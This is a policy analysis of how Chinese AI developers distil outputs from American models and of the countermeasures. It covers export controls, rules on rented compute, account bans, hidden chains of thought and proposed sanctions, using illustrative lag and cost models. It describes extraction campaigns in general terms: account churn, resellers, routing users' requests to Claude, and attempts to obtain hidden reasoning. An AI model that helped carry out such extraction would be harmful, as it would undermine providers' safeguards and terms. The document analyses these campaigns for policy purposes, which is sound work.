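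The market for outside data shows early signs of growth. In April, Lambert was surprised by how little outside data the Chinese laboratories seemed to use. By July he was hearing about new data companies and laboratories that wanted to buy from them, though he gave no names or amounts. Brand cautioned that the laboratories may not have disclosed everything in April, and Lambert told Shao that communications staff sat in on the meetings. Some of the apparent growth may therefore have happened before April.

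Even a mature industry couldn't replace a teacher model at every scale. Lambert says that experts in fields such as law, health care and finance charge hundreds of dollars an hour, and he doesn't expect Chinese companies to pay for much of their work. If a worked solution takes an expert two hours at $200 an hour, a dataset of 1,000 solutions, the size of s1 or LIMO, would cost $400,000, which any serious developer can afford. A dataset of 800,000, as many as DeepSeek made with R1, would cost $320 million and take about 800 people a year. That is more than the $216 million Z.AI spent on all its R&D computing from mid-2024 to mid-2025. Chinese wages would reduce the cost, but experts are still a much better substitute for the small dataset that gets a model started than for the millions of examples that might follow.

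Chinese companies may also be able to buy American data late and at a discount. A researcher at a Beijing laboratory told Shao that American companies pay tens of millions of dollars, sometimes perhaps $100 million, for exclusive rights to an unusual dataset. Chinese companies, the researcher said, wait two or three months for the exclusivity to expire, then pay a tenth or a twentieth of the price. This is one person's secondhand account. If it is accurate, part of the Chinese lag comes from waiting for datasets to get cheaper, and a rule about model outputs wouldn't shorten that wait.

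### Independent laboratories and those inside large companies

Some developers may need American model outputs more than others. Interconnected describes DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Z.AI and StepFun as independent laboratories that struggle to get good data. Alibaba's Qwen team, Xiaomi's MiMo, ByteDance's Seed and Tencent's Hunyuan belong to large technology companies and can use data from the rest of the business, much as Google can train Gemini on YouTube videos. Losing access to American outputs would therefore hurt the independent laboratories most.

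Interconnected's main evidence was that Anthropic had accused only three independent laboratories in February. It argued that Anthropic would have named the big companies if it had caught them. Anthropic has since named big companies, including Alibaba and Xiaomi. Its September counts attribute about 80% of the exchanges to Alibaba.

The distinction could still be right, because a company can make heavy use of something it doesn't need. Alibaba can draw on its other businesses for data and may find Claude's answers convenient. But Interconnected itself says that laboratories want chains of thought from distillation to use in post-training, and ByteDance's videos and Xiaomi's records of how people use its devices contain few of those. They could help a model understand video or operate a phone, but would help much less with mathematics or programming.

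### More reinforcement learning

A developer can also rely more on its own reinforcement learning, which Millidge considers the main source of progress. DeepSeek used it successfully to train R1-Zero without any worked examples. Moonshot already does much of this work itself. Its Kimi Team reports that it post-trained Kimi K2 on computer-generated examples of multi-step tasks, then applied reinforcement learning in real and simulated environments. K2 scored 65.8% on SWE-bench Verified.

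The American agencies allege that Moonshot also trained K2 on data from GPT-4o, so K2 may not show that a developer can do without a teacher. Reinforcement learning takes chip time and thousands of practice tasks that someone has to build, so a developer that replaces a teacher this way has less chip time and labor for other work.

### How gains spread among Chinese developers

CNAS argues that once one Chinese developer has acquired an American model's capabilities, others can freely distil them from that developer's model. This is hard to prevent because the leading Chinese companies publish many of their models' weights. If an American rule stopped all Chinese developers but one from distilling an American model, the rest could then still get its capabilities indirectly.

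The illustrative model gives an idea of how much such a leak would matter. Assume again that outputs make up half of what a follower learns from the leader, so that a complete ban would raise its lag from seven months to 14. Now let one developer, with score $B$, keep its access, stay seven months behind and publish its weights immediately. The other followers replace the leader's outputs with this developer's:

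$$F' = a + \frac{k}{2}(L - F) + \frac{k}{2}(B - F)$$

The followers' lag settles at ten and a half months. The single leak therefore halves the ban's effect, whether their own work adds 3 or 9 points a year.

This assumes that followers learn as easily from a Chinese model's outputs as from an American one's. An argument on Lambert's podcast suggests that capabilities don't spread easily from any model. If the best open models owed their quality to distillation, everyone could catch up with GLM or Kimi K3 by training on their outputs, but supervised fine-tuning alone doesn't achieve that. Lambert also told Shao that Chinese laboratories don't build on a shared DeepSeek model. They test DeepSeek's ideas, find that some don't improve their own models, and pay for their own pre-training. One laboratory's pre-training run took so long that Lambert wondered whether the company would have survived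 a failure. Companies would be unlikely to take that risk if copying a rival worked as well.

But this argument also applies to American models. If a developer can't catch up with K3 by training on its answers, it can't catch up with Claude that way either. The less followers can learn from each other, the less they were probably learning from the American models. It would be hard to argue both that distillation drives Chinese progress and that one leak wouldn't matter.

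### An American model that started with Chinese outputs

Model outputs also flow from China to the United States. In July 2026, the American company Thinking Machines released an open-weight model, Inkling. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that Inkling's final training phase used data from existing open models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot. This was possible because Moonshot had published the finished model's weights. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) presents that release as a way to speed up progress across the field.

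Thinking Machines describes a fairly small role for the Chinese data. It pre-trained Inkling on 45 trillion tokens, then began post-training with supervised fine-tuning on examples that K2.5 and other open-weight models had generated. The fine-tuning used a small fraction of the computing power, while reinforcement learning used most of it. Inkling made more than 30 million attempts during reinforcement learning, over five times as many as R1-Zero, and its reasoning scores rose throughout.

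The company's own comparison shows how capable the model became as a result. SWE-bench Pro tests programming, Terminal-Bench tests command-line work, and MCP Atlas tests the use of software tools. Nemotron 3 Ultra is an American open-weight model from Nvidia.

| Test | Inkling | Kimi K2.5 | Nemotron 3 Ultra | GLM 5.2 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 87.2% | 87.9% | 86.7% | 89.5% | 92.6% |
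| SWE-bench Pro | 54.3% | 50.7% | 46.4% | 62.1% | 80.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 63.8% | 51.3% | 56.4% | 82.7% | 84.6% |
| MCP Atlas | 74.1% | 64.0% | 44.7% | 77.8% | 83.3% |

Inkling roughly equals K2.5 on science questions and beats it on the three tests of practical work. An open-weight teacher and a lot of reinforcement learning were evidently enough to reach that level. Inkling still trails GLM 5.2, whose developer, Z.AI, is among the companies accused of distilling Claude. Training on American outputs may explain part of the gap, but Inkling was also Thinking Machines' first major training effort.

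The result is only partly reassuring for a Chinese developer that has lost access to its American teacher model. Thinking Machines trained Inkling on Nvidia's GB300 systems, and a company with fewer or older chips couldn't run as much reinforcement learning in the same time. K2.5 may also have passed on something it learned from Claude, since Moonshot was one of the three companies Anthropic accused in February. Sequoia's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* describes this as a general pattern, with capabilities passing from American frontier models to Chinese open-weight models and then back to Western developers. Sequoia is a venture capital firm, and the start-ups it invests in would benefit from the cheaper access to American models that it recommends.

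### What a Chinese limit on open models would do

China might close this route by limiting foreign access to its most advanced models. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, says that officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss this. The Ministry of Commerce had been consulting developers for about a month, according to Mint's *Beijing meets Alibaba & ByteDance, mulls curbing overseas access*, and officials discussed whether to include open-weight models. Any limits might apply only to future models, and officials hadn't made a decision. There was still no final policy when Sequoia wrote about the proposal after Inkling's release.

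Other signs suggest continued openness. Later in July, Xi Jinping committed China to open-source AI in a speech, though according to Lambert, the speech gave no details. Alibaba also announced that its next large Qwen model would be open-weight. These statements don't rule out a limit on the best models.

Western developers could keep using the models they had already downloaded, but Sequoia worries that their products would fall behind without new Chinese models to build on. It cites figures showing that 69% of new adaptations of open models in February 2026 were based on Qwen models, up from 1% in January 2024. Developers could switch to American open-weight models such as Inkling, but according to Thinking Machines' figures, Inkling scores about 8 points lower than GLM 5.2 on SWE-bench Pro and 19 points lower on Terminal-Bench.

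The loss would probably be smaller for Thinking Machines itself, because it needed K2.5 only to start post-training, and Inkling can now generate the first examples for its successor. American companies could also let each other train on their closed models' outputs, which their terms of service currently forbid. Sequoia proposes that they sell this right to approved Western developers, perhaps only for older models. But the US government may make the shortage worse. Lambert says officials are considering ways to restrict the best Chinese open-weight models in the United States, probably through the threat of legal action rather than an explicit ban.

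A Chinese limit on open releases would also affect China's own developers, because a company can't publish weights only for Chinese users. Anyone who downloads them can pass them on abroad. If Beijing ended open releases to keep the best models from foreigners, Chinese developers would no longer get each other's new models for free. They would have to buy access from a rival or do the work themselves, and an American rule that cut off Claude and GPT would then hurt them more.

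## Chip export controls and the incentive to train on outputs

A developer that loses access to American models' outputs can train on the outputs of open-weight models or do more reinforcement learning of its own. Both require chips, and the United States has restricted China's supply of advanced chips since October 2022. If the shortage makes training on American models' outputs more attractive, the controls may have encouraged the distillation that American companies now complain about. Distillation could also offset part of the controls' effect, even if Chinese developers do it for reasons unrelated to chips.

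### The controls since 2022

The first controls covered chips that exceeded limits on processing power and on the speed at which chips exchange data. Nvidia then designed the H800, a weakened version of its H100 that complied with the limits, for the Chinese market, as the policy researcher Gregory Allen explained in testimony to the House science committee. BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that runs the controls, tightened them in October 2023. Since that November, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in China. The requirement also covers those companies' subsidiaries in other countries, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

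It was much less clear whether a Chinese company could rent the same chips in someone else's data centre. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips as data centres there began to supply computing power to China. On ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast from January 2025, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said that Malaysia alone had added around three gigawatts of data centres in a few years, much of it for ByteDance and other Chinese companies. Three gigawatts was roughly Meta's worldwide capacity at the start of 2024.

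The United States then tightened its export controls before loosening them. In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which also put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control for the first time, according to *Sovereign by necessity* (2026). Four months later the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule, and in January 2026 it loosened the older controls too. BIS announced in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that it would consider sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, say the decision to sell H200s helps Chinese companies make up for their lack of computing power in the short term.

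Chinese developers seem to feel the chip shortage. Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem* quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that money had never been a problem for the company, but bans on chip shipments were.

### Buying solutions or searching for them

Economists call two inputs substitutes if a shortage of one makes a company want more of the other, as with butter and margarine, and complements if it makes the company want less, as with cars and petrol. Chips and model outputs can be both, because outputs can replace chips for only some of a developer's tasks.

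One of those jobs is finding worked solutions to hard problems. A developer can have its own model try each problem until a checking program accepts an answer, or it can buy answers from a stronger model, which runs on American chips. Suppose it wants 500,000 correct solutions of 8,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens, about what Epoch AI considers enough to distil DeepSeek-R1. The chip time it needs is

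$$\text{chip-hours} = \frac{N \times T}{3600 \times r \times p}$$

where $N$ is the number of solutions, $T$ the tokens in each attempt, $r$ the tokens a chip generates per second and $p$ the share of attempts that succeed.

Assume the model uses 37 billion parameters for each token, as R1 does, and needs two arithmetic operations per parameter. An H100 can perform about $10^{15}$ operations a second. If it manages a tenth of that while generating text, it produces about 1,350 tokens a second. Assume it rents for $2 an hour.

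| Attempts that succeed | Chip-hours | Rent | Time on 750 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2,700 | $5,500 | 4 hours |
| 1% | 82,000 | $160,000 | 5 days |
| 0.1% | 820,000 | $1.6 million | 46 days |
| 0.01% | 8.2 million | $16 million | 15 months |

If the American model costs $25 per million tokens and gets half the problems right, the developer has to buy 8 billion tokens for $200,000. This is cheaper than searching for solutions with its own model only for problems that its model solves less than about once in 120 attempts.

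A chip shortage makes buying outputs the cheaper option for more problems. If the controls tripled the value of an hour of chip time to the developer, buying would be cheaper whenever its own model succeeded less than once in 40 attempts. So the controls do give developers more reason to use American outputs, but mostly for problems near the limit of what their own models can do. This fits Lambert's view that outputs help most when a model enters a new domain.

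The example probably overstates how much searching is needed, because a model trained on the solutions it has already found will succeed more often on the remaining problems. The developer can also keep the solutions for its next model, however it got them. If the model never succeeds, though, the developer needs another source for the first solutions.

### What a distiller still needs chips for

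Anthropic argues that chips and outputs are complements because extraction at scale "requires access to advanced chips", so chip controls also limit distillation. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from the think tank IAPS, makes the same point but cites Anthropic for it.

By the same rough arithmetic, extraction itself probably needs few chips. Sending requests needs almost none, because the model runs on the provider's chips. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, and an H100 might reach 40% of its full speed. Fine-tuning the 37-billion-parameter model on 4 billion tokens would then take about 600 chip-hours. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have got 100 billion tokens from Claude. Training on all of them would take about 15,000 chip-hours, or less than a day on 750 H100s.

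The rest of the work needs far more compute. Epoch AI estimates that R1's training took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations, which comes to 2.8 million chip-hours, or five months on 750 H100s. Training on the 100 billion tokens would add about half a percent. Finding out which outputs help can also take a lot of compute. A hundred trial runs on the full 100 billion tokens would use over half as much as training R1 did.

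A developer also needs chips to serve its customers. Moonshot and DeepSeek needed fewer of their own when they secretly passed users' requests to Claude, which answered them on chips whose use the controls didn't restrict. It isn't clear from Anthropic's description whether they did this to save chips or to give better answers.

Anthropic's claim is therefore misleading if it means that chip controls could stop a company from collecting and training on Claude's answers. It holds for the whole process of building a competitive model, because a developer with too few chips to pre-train a strong base model or run large-scale reinforcement learning can't make much use of the answers. When chips become scarce, a developer will probably rely more on outputs for each model but train fewer or smaller models, so the total amount of distillation could rise or fall.

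### Whether the controls caused the distillation

Distillation is common where chips are plentiful. Google and OpenAI distil their own models, and Musk's admission was about xAI, which has some of the world's largest data centres. Export controls can't be the reason in any of these cases.

Chinese developers have other motives for training on model outputs. Anthropic quoted a former ByteDance researcher as saying that Chinese laboratories use distillation as a shortcut to avoid investing in their own data pipelines. According to Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, independent laboratories also lack good data, and Beijing wants cheap AI in factories.

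Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, testimony to a House committee, attributes Chinese developers' chip shortage to limited capital as well as export controls. Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft's capital spending on AI was about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Without any export controls, most Chinese developers would still have fewer chips than their American rivals and a reason to use them sparingly.

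If the controls were a major cause, distillation should have increased after they tightened and perhaps slowed after they loosened. The record is short:

| Date | Change in the controls | Reported distillation by Chinese developers |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Tighter limits on chips | No counts |
| Late 2024 | No major change | DeepSeek's campaign begins, according to American agencies |
| January 2026 | H200 sales reviewed case by case | Anthropic reports 16 million exchanges in February |
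| May 2026 | BIS confirms that foreign subsidiaries need licences | Anthropic counts about 190 million exchanges, mostly from May to July |

DeepSeek's campaign began about a year after the controls tightened, a plausible delay if the controls prompted it. Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND, cited in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *DeepSeek, Distillation, and AI IP Theft*, said the controls became robust only in October 2023 and wouldn't show their full effect immediately. Training chips last three to four years, so companies could keep using the ones they already had. But OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model around the same time, in late 2024, and long worked reasoning gave developers a new reason to want American outputs, whatever chips they had.

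The growth in traffic during 2026 followed a loosening of the controls, which is evidence against them being the main driver. That evidence is weak because companies allowed to apply for a licence didn't necessarily have the chips, Anthropic had looked at more companies by September, and much of the traffic it reported in February may have come before the January change.

Analysts also disagree about whether the shortage has been getting worse. CNAS describes China's deficit in computing power as large and growing. Epoch AI guessed in April, with low confidence, that the overall gap in computing power between American and Chinese companies hadn't changed much, though it expected the gap to widen. If Epoch AI is right, a worsening shortage can't explain the rise in distillation before then, but better models to copy and more resellers could.

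### How much of the controls' effect distillation cancels

Distillation can weaken the export controls even if the controls didn't cause it. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.AI combined. If distillation makes computing power four times as effective, which fits Epoch AI's rough guess, a company with a tenth of the leader's computing power could perform as if it had four tenths.

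Distillation can make a company's chips more productive without weakening an export control, because a company with plenty of chips could distil too. Suppose a control cuts a company's chips to a fifth, and training on outputs makes each chip four times as productive. The company still has only a fifth of the effective computing power it would have had without the control. Distillation offsets the control only if it helps more when chips are short. It probably does. Epoch AI notes that training on a rival's outputs mainly helps a company catch up, and a company near the frontier has less catching up to do.

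The illustrative model of a leader and a follower includes this effect, because the follower learns more as the gap widens. In the earlier example, the follower's own work supplies 9 of its 15 points a year. Here we also assume that outputs make up half of what it learns from the leader, and that a chip control cuts its own work to 6 points.

| What the follower loses | Lag after two years | Lag in the long run |
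|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7 months | 7 months |
| Chips | 9.6 months | 10.5 months |
| Outputs | 10.5 months | 14 months |
| Both | 13.9 months | 21 months |

In the long run, the export control adds 7 months to the lag of a follower that can't distil and 3.5 months to the lag of one that can, so distillation halves the control's effect. Over two years, distillation reduces the effect by less, from 3.4 months to 2.6.

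These figures assume that a developer needs no chips to learn from the leader. If the control also slowed that learning by a fifth, a follower that can distil would end up 13 months behind instead of 10.5. The more a developer needs chips to make use of outputs, the less distillation can undermine a chip control.

IAPS proposes that the government consider penalising distillation by putting the companies responsible on the Entity List, a trade blacklist. BIS would then refuse licences for chip exports to them by default, whereas it now considers some chips case by case. The threat might deter a company that hopes to buy H200s. But once listed, the company would have fewer chips, no H200 purchases left to lose and more reason to pay for an American model's solutions to train on.

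### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) is the most prominent argument for restricting chips and outputs together. It says that Chinese companies stay close to the frontier by smuggling chips or renting them abroad, and by distilling American models and using them in their own research.

In the first scenario, the United States has largely closed both channels by 2028, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, with the lead growing. In the second, it has left the loopholes open or loosened the controls, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Chinese companies also sell cheap, good-enough AI around the world. They run it on older chips, which they can spare because they have American ones at home.

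Anthropic supports the scenarios with estimates of chip supply. One analysis found that Huawei would produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Another study estimated that stronger controls would leave America with about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. But the paper doesn't show how such figures would result in a lead of 12 to 24 months.

In the illustrative model, a follower that loses access to both chips and outputs is about 14 months behind after two years, near the bottom of Anthropic's range, while a follower that loses only one is less than a year behind. This result makAnthropic's range conceivable, but the model's inputs are assumptions too. Anthropic's paper has no scenario in which the government cuts off only chips or only outputs, so it can't show how much each contributes to the gap.

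Anthropic would benefit from nearly everything it recommends. Tighter chip controls would hold back its Chinese competitors, action against distillation would protect Claude, and promoting American AI abroad would bring it customers. This is a reason to look for support from people with different interests. The paper quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company, who called the impact of supplying American chips to China "huge, really huge". He presumably wants to buy them, but his account is consistent with what DeepSeek's chief executive has said.

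### How long controls can hold China back

Critics mostly accept that the controls slow China down, but doubt that the effect will last. Chan told Congress that the controls have helped slow Chinese AI in the near term but are unlikely to halt it in the long run. The controls have also pushed China to build its own chip industry. Nvidia had 90% or more of China's AI chip market before 2023, but by 2025 Chinese chips made up nearly 41% of it. Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its latest Ascend chips in 2026.

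That 41% doesn't contradict Anthropic's figures for Huawei. It is a share of what China bought while the controls kept out Nvidia's best products, and a market can have many domestic chips and still be short of computing power. Chan agrees that individual Chinese chips will probably stay well behind Nvidia's.

A shortage may also make engineers more inventive. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) suggested that the controls might be speeding up China's progress by pushing its engineers to use computing power more efficiently. Chan gives examples, including DeepSeek's method for processing long texts with less computation and Moonshot's use of less precise numbers to reduce the computing power its models need to run. These methods save chips without using anyone else's outputs, so distillation is one of several possible responses to a shortage.

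Anthropic replies that companies need computing power to run the experiments that lead to better methods. Epoch AI largely agrees. It points out that companies with plenty of computing power developed many of the most notable innovations, including reasoning models, and can also copy published Chinese methods. The steady seven-month lag is evidence against the idea that controls have sped up China's progress overall, but it doesn't rule this out, because nobody knows what the lag would have been without the controls.

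Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chips are not a permanent chokepoint because algorithms are improving, enforcement is weak and the grey market is growing fast. Elly Rostoum, writing for the think tank CEPA, says restricting chip sales gives American companies "a handful of years". She means this as a criticism, but a lead of several years would be longer than the one Anthropic hopes for. The two sides disagree more about the value of the extra time than about how long the controls might work.

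### The rule on rented chips

In November 2026 the government moved to close the rental route with a rule that took effect on the 19th. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre abroad if they know that the centre provides, or will provide, Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of computing power. That equals about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which credits TechCrunch with the conversion.

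When applying its threshold, BIS adds up the access that Chinese companies get at one data centre, or at several that share workloads, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low, since the Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence. The new rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content, such as those used by online shops.

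The rule also applies to chips that are already abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says operators that already provided this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. BIS will decide on applications case by case. A separate provision requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever uses them, unless the recipient belongs to an American company and the supplier files monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that a similar requirement applies to the United Arab Emirates, with its own exceptions.

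The rule may not survive in its current form. WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the authority to impose everything in it without a new law, and BIS had previously advised that its regulations didn't cover providing computing power as a service. BIS now maintains that some rentals have needed licences since 2023, including those where a Chinese company uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. In January 2026, the House voted 369 to 22 for a bill to restrict remote access, but it hasn't become law.

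The threshold limits some kinds of work much more than others for a developer that trains on American outputs. The developer could still fine-tune on billions of bought tokens with 750 rented H100s. It could also search for solutions in several unconnected data centres, since each attempt is independent. It couldn't easily pre-train a model much larger than R1 this way, because that takes many chips working closely together. If BIS refuses most licences, the stage of distillation that needs the least compute will remain possible, but the stages that make distillation worthwhile will become harder.

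The rule might even affect the supply of outputs. According to Holland & Knight, BIS's explanation of the rule also covers data centres whose customers provide AI models to Chinese companies, even if those customers aren't Chinese. That wording could include some intermediaries that host models abroad. However, BIS evidently had computing power in mind, and the same rule formally abolishes the Diffusion Rule's control on model weights.

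Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents the computing power it trains on and prefers foreign suppliers, according to an unnamed source in a Reuters report carried by Boursorama. The Information reported that Moonshot had cancelled a $150 million contract for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. Moonshot declined to comment. It has been looking for chips in Europe, but the licence requirement for data centres applies there too. At the same time, it has become harder for Moonshot to get answers from Claude and GPT, so either problem could cause the delays that people close to the company expect.

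## Rules that restrict who can query a model

OpenAI and Anthropic made it harder for Moonshot to train on GPT and Claude, though no law required them to. The US government has focused on restricting which chips Chinese companies can buy or rent. Its one known order restricting access to particular models lasted no more than a month. Most of the evidence about access rules therefore comes from restrictions that companies placed on their own customers.

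### What the companies do themselves

The main American developers restrict Chinese customers to different degrees. The Atlantic Council, a think tank, compared their policies in July 2026. Google allowed customers in Hong Kong and Singapore to use its services under policies that ban distillation. OpenAI restricted access in mainland China and Hong Kong, but served some Chinese-owned companies in places where it said it could enforce its protections. Anthropic limited access in China and Hong Kong, and had reportedly acted against distillation carried out through subsidiaries in Singapore. In June, OpenAI suspended API customers affiliated with Alibaba because it suspected them of distillation.

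A ban on certain customers works only if the company knows who its customers are. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026), Anthropic has tightened its identity checks where fraudulent accounts were most common and uses software to detect distillation in its traffic. It is also looking for ways to make Claude's answers less useful as training data. But in the campaigns Anthropic disclosed in February, new accounts replaced the banned ones within hours.

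Replacing closed accounts still costs money, and the cost per exchange is higher when accounts are closed sooner. The accounts in the February disclosure averaged about 670 exchanges each, and the Alibaba accounts that Anthropic reported in June averaged about 1,150. Suppose a new account costs the distiller $50 (an invented figure) and lasts 1,000 exchanges. That adds 5 cents to the 20-cent price of an 8,000-token answer at $25 per million tokens. If the provider closes the account after 100 exchanges, it adds 50 cents, and the answer costs three and a half times its list price.

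A provider can make distillation much more expensive by catching accounts sooner, even if it never catches all of them. But this would raise the cost of 500,000 answers from $100,000 to only $350,000, which a large developer can afford. Interruptions may matter more than the price, because a team that keeps losing access can't plan its training around a steady supply of answers.

Unlike restrictions on who can query a model, hiding the chain of thought doesn't depend on knowing who is asking, because it makes each answer less informative for every customer. Distillers evidently think the hidden reasoning is worth pursuing. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI broke up an effort to obtain its models' hidden reasoning, and connected some of those involved to Moonshot.

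In April, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also began sharing information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they founded with Microsoft in 2023, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026). This could make it harder for a developer blocked by one company to switch to another company's models.

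### What the government has done

In a White House memorandum dated 23 April 2026 (NSTM-4), Michael Kratsios, the director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused foreign entities based mainly in China of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to Fudan University, he proposed that the government share information with AI companies, help them coordinate their defences and explore ways to hold foreign distillers accountable. He didn't name any companies (Defense One, 2026), and he acknowledged that legitimate distillation is a vital part of making open models.

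Kratsios addressed the memo to federal agencies. It doesn't require American companies to refuse any customer, and it doesn't forbid Chinese developers to train on the answers they get. A national security memorandum in June likewise directed officials, including the defence secretary and the head of the NSA, to work with companies on protecting models from theft and copying, according to GovExec (2026).

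A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, would punish foreign developers for "model extraction attacks". The version that Representative Bill Huizenga introduced on 15 April defines these as extracting a closed American model's capabilities without authorisation in order to build or improve another model. The developer must also have got around an access control, used false credentials or broken terms of service that forbid training on the outputs. Any one of these is enough, so American companies would partly decide what counts as an attack when they write their terms. The bill applies only to foreign persons, so it wouldn't cover xAI's use of OpenAI's models.

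The government would have 180 days to complete a first assessment identifying the attackers. The State Department would publish their names, and the president could block any property they have in the United States. Within 210 days, a committee of officials would vote on whether to add them to the Entity List, a trade blacklist. However, the committee would consider only attacks that took place after the first assessment. If the assessment took the full 180 days, the committee might consider only a month of activity and none of the campaigns Anthropic has reported.

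The bill would affect followers mainly through the threat of penalties, which might not come until more than six months after it became law. It wouldn't require American companies to check their customers.

The bill apparently hadn't become law by early December 2026. The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), which tracks the bill, shows that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version 43–0 in April and that the full House had yet to vote. In mid-November, Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) was still urging Congress to pass it.

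Chip controls have got further in Congress than H.R. 8283. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders agreed to attach three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. H.R. 8283 isn't one of the three, although the committee advanced it on the same day as one of them, the MATCH Act. If Congress doesn't pass H.R. 8283 before its term ends in early January, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

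Another proposal, from October, would have the federal standards agency NIST agree with industry on a definition of distillation attacks and publish advice on preventing them. Following the advice would be voluntary, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*.

### Threats of sanctions

The U.S. government doesn't need a new law to impose sanctions. In July, a senior White House official accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3 (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*). The same month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced an investigation into Chinese theft of intellectual property and said sanctions were possible. In November, Hansen was still calling for Entity List penalties against the accused developers, so the government had evidently not yet imposed them.

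Just Security argues for tightening restrictions in stages. The government would start by putting DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List. If they kept distilling American models, it would bar American cloud companies from renting them computing power for training and sanction the individuals and account resellers involved. As a last step, it would block all of a developer's property and transactions in the United States. Just Security sees the lack of consequences as the main problem, because a company that succeeds in distilling an American model gains a lot and risks almost nothing, even if detection improves.

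Z.AI's record is a reason to doubt that the Entity List would be enough to stop distillation. BIS put the company on the list in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military. A year and a half later, Anthropic attributed 3.4 million exchanges with Claude to it. Z.AI is an imperfect test, because it couldn't have got off the list by giving up distillation. Just Security recommends telling companies exactly what they would have to do to escape the penalties, which might make listing them more effective.

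China could also retaliate against sanctions. Just Security considers limits on critical mineral exports the most serious form this could take, because the United States has little capacity to process heavy rare earths. A government that fears retaliation may keep threatening sanctions without ever imposing them.

### The June suspension of Fable and Mythos

In June 2026, the Commerce Department issued a directive that led Anthropic to suspend access to Fable and Mythos. The department then lifted the restrictions, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July. The Atlantic Council describes this as a brief attempt to use export controls to keep adversaries away from frontier models. Afterwards, the government again let companies decide whom to serve.

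A government order removed two possible teacher models and then restored them, but the interruption was too short to serve as a natural experiment. In the illustrative model of a leader and a follower, suppose the follower loses all American outputs for a month, and that these make up half of what it learns from the leader. Its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index at the end of the month is a quarter of a point lower than it would have been if its own work supplies 9 of the 15 points it gains each year, or half a point lower if its own work supplies 3. That loss equals 6 to 12 days of progress and is much smaller than Epoch AI's margins of error.

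The suspension also left many American models available, including other Claude models, GPT and Gemini. Anthropic attributed more than 3 million exchanges to Z.AI over ten days in June alone. Only one of the distillation cases in Anthropic's September account involved Fable or Mythos. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, six months after K2.5, but had probably finished most of the training before June.

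To test an access rule, the government would have to keep it in force for longer than the six months between Moonshot's major releases. The rule would also have to cover comparable models from every American company, and even then developers could train for a while on answers they had saved. The suspension does show that the Commerce Department can get a company to withdraw a model at short notice, and that the department may not be willing to keep the model off the market for long.

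### Reuters on Z.AI and Moonshot

On 26 November 2026, Reuters published the most direct evidence so far that losing access to the outputs of American models slows Chinese developers. The report, which The Business Times carried as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), relies on anonymous sources close to Z.AI and Moonshot.

Z.AI missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model, which has roughly 3 trillion parameters. One of Reuters' sources said that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation had contributed to the delay. Z.AI still hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of the year, but the same source said that new limits on rented computing power could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

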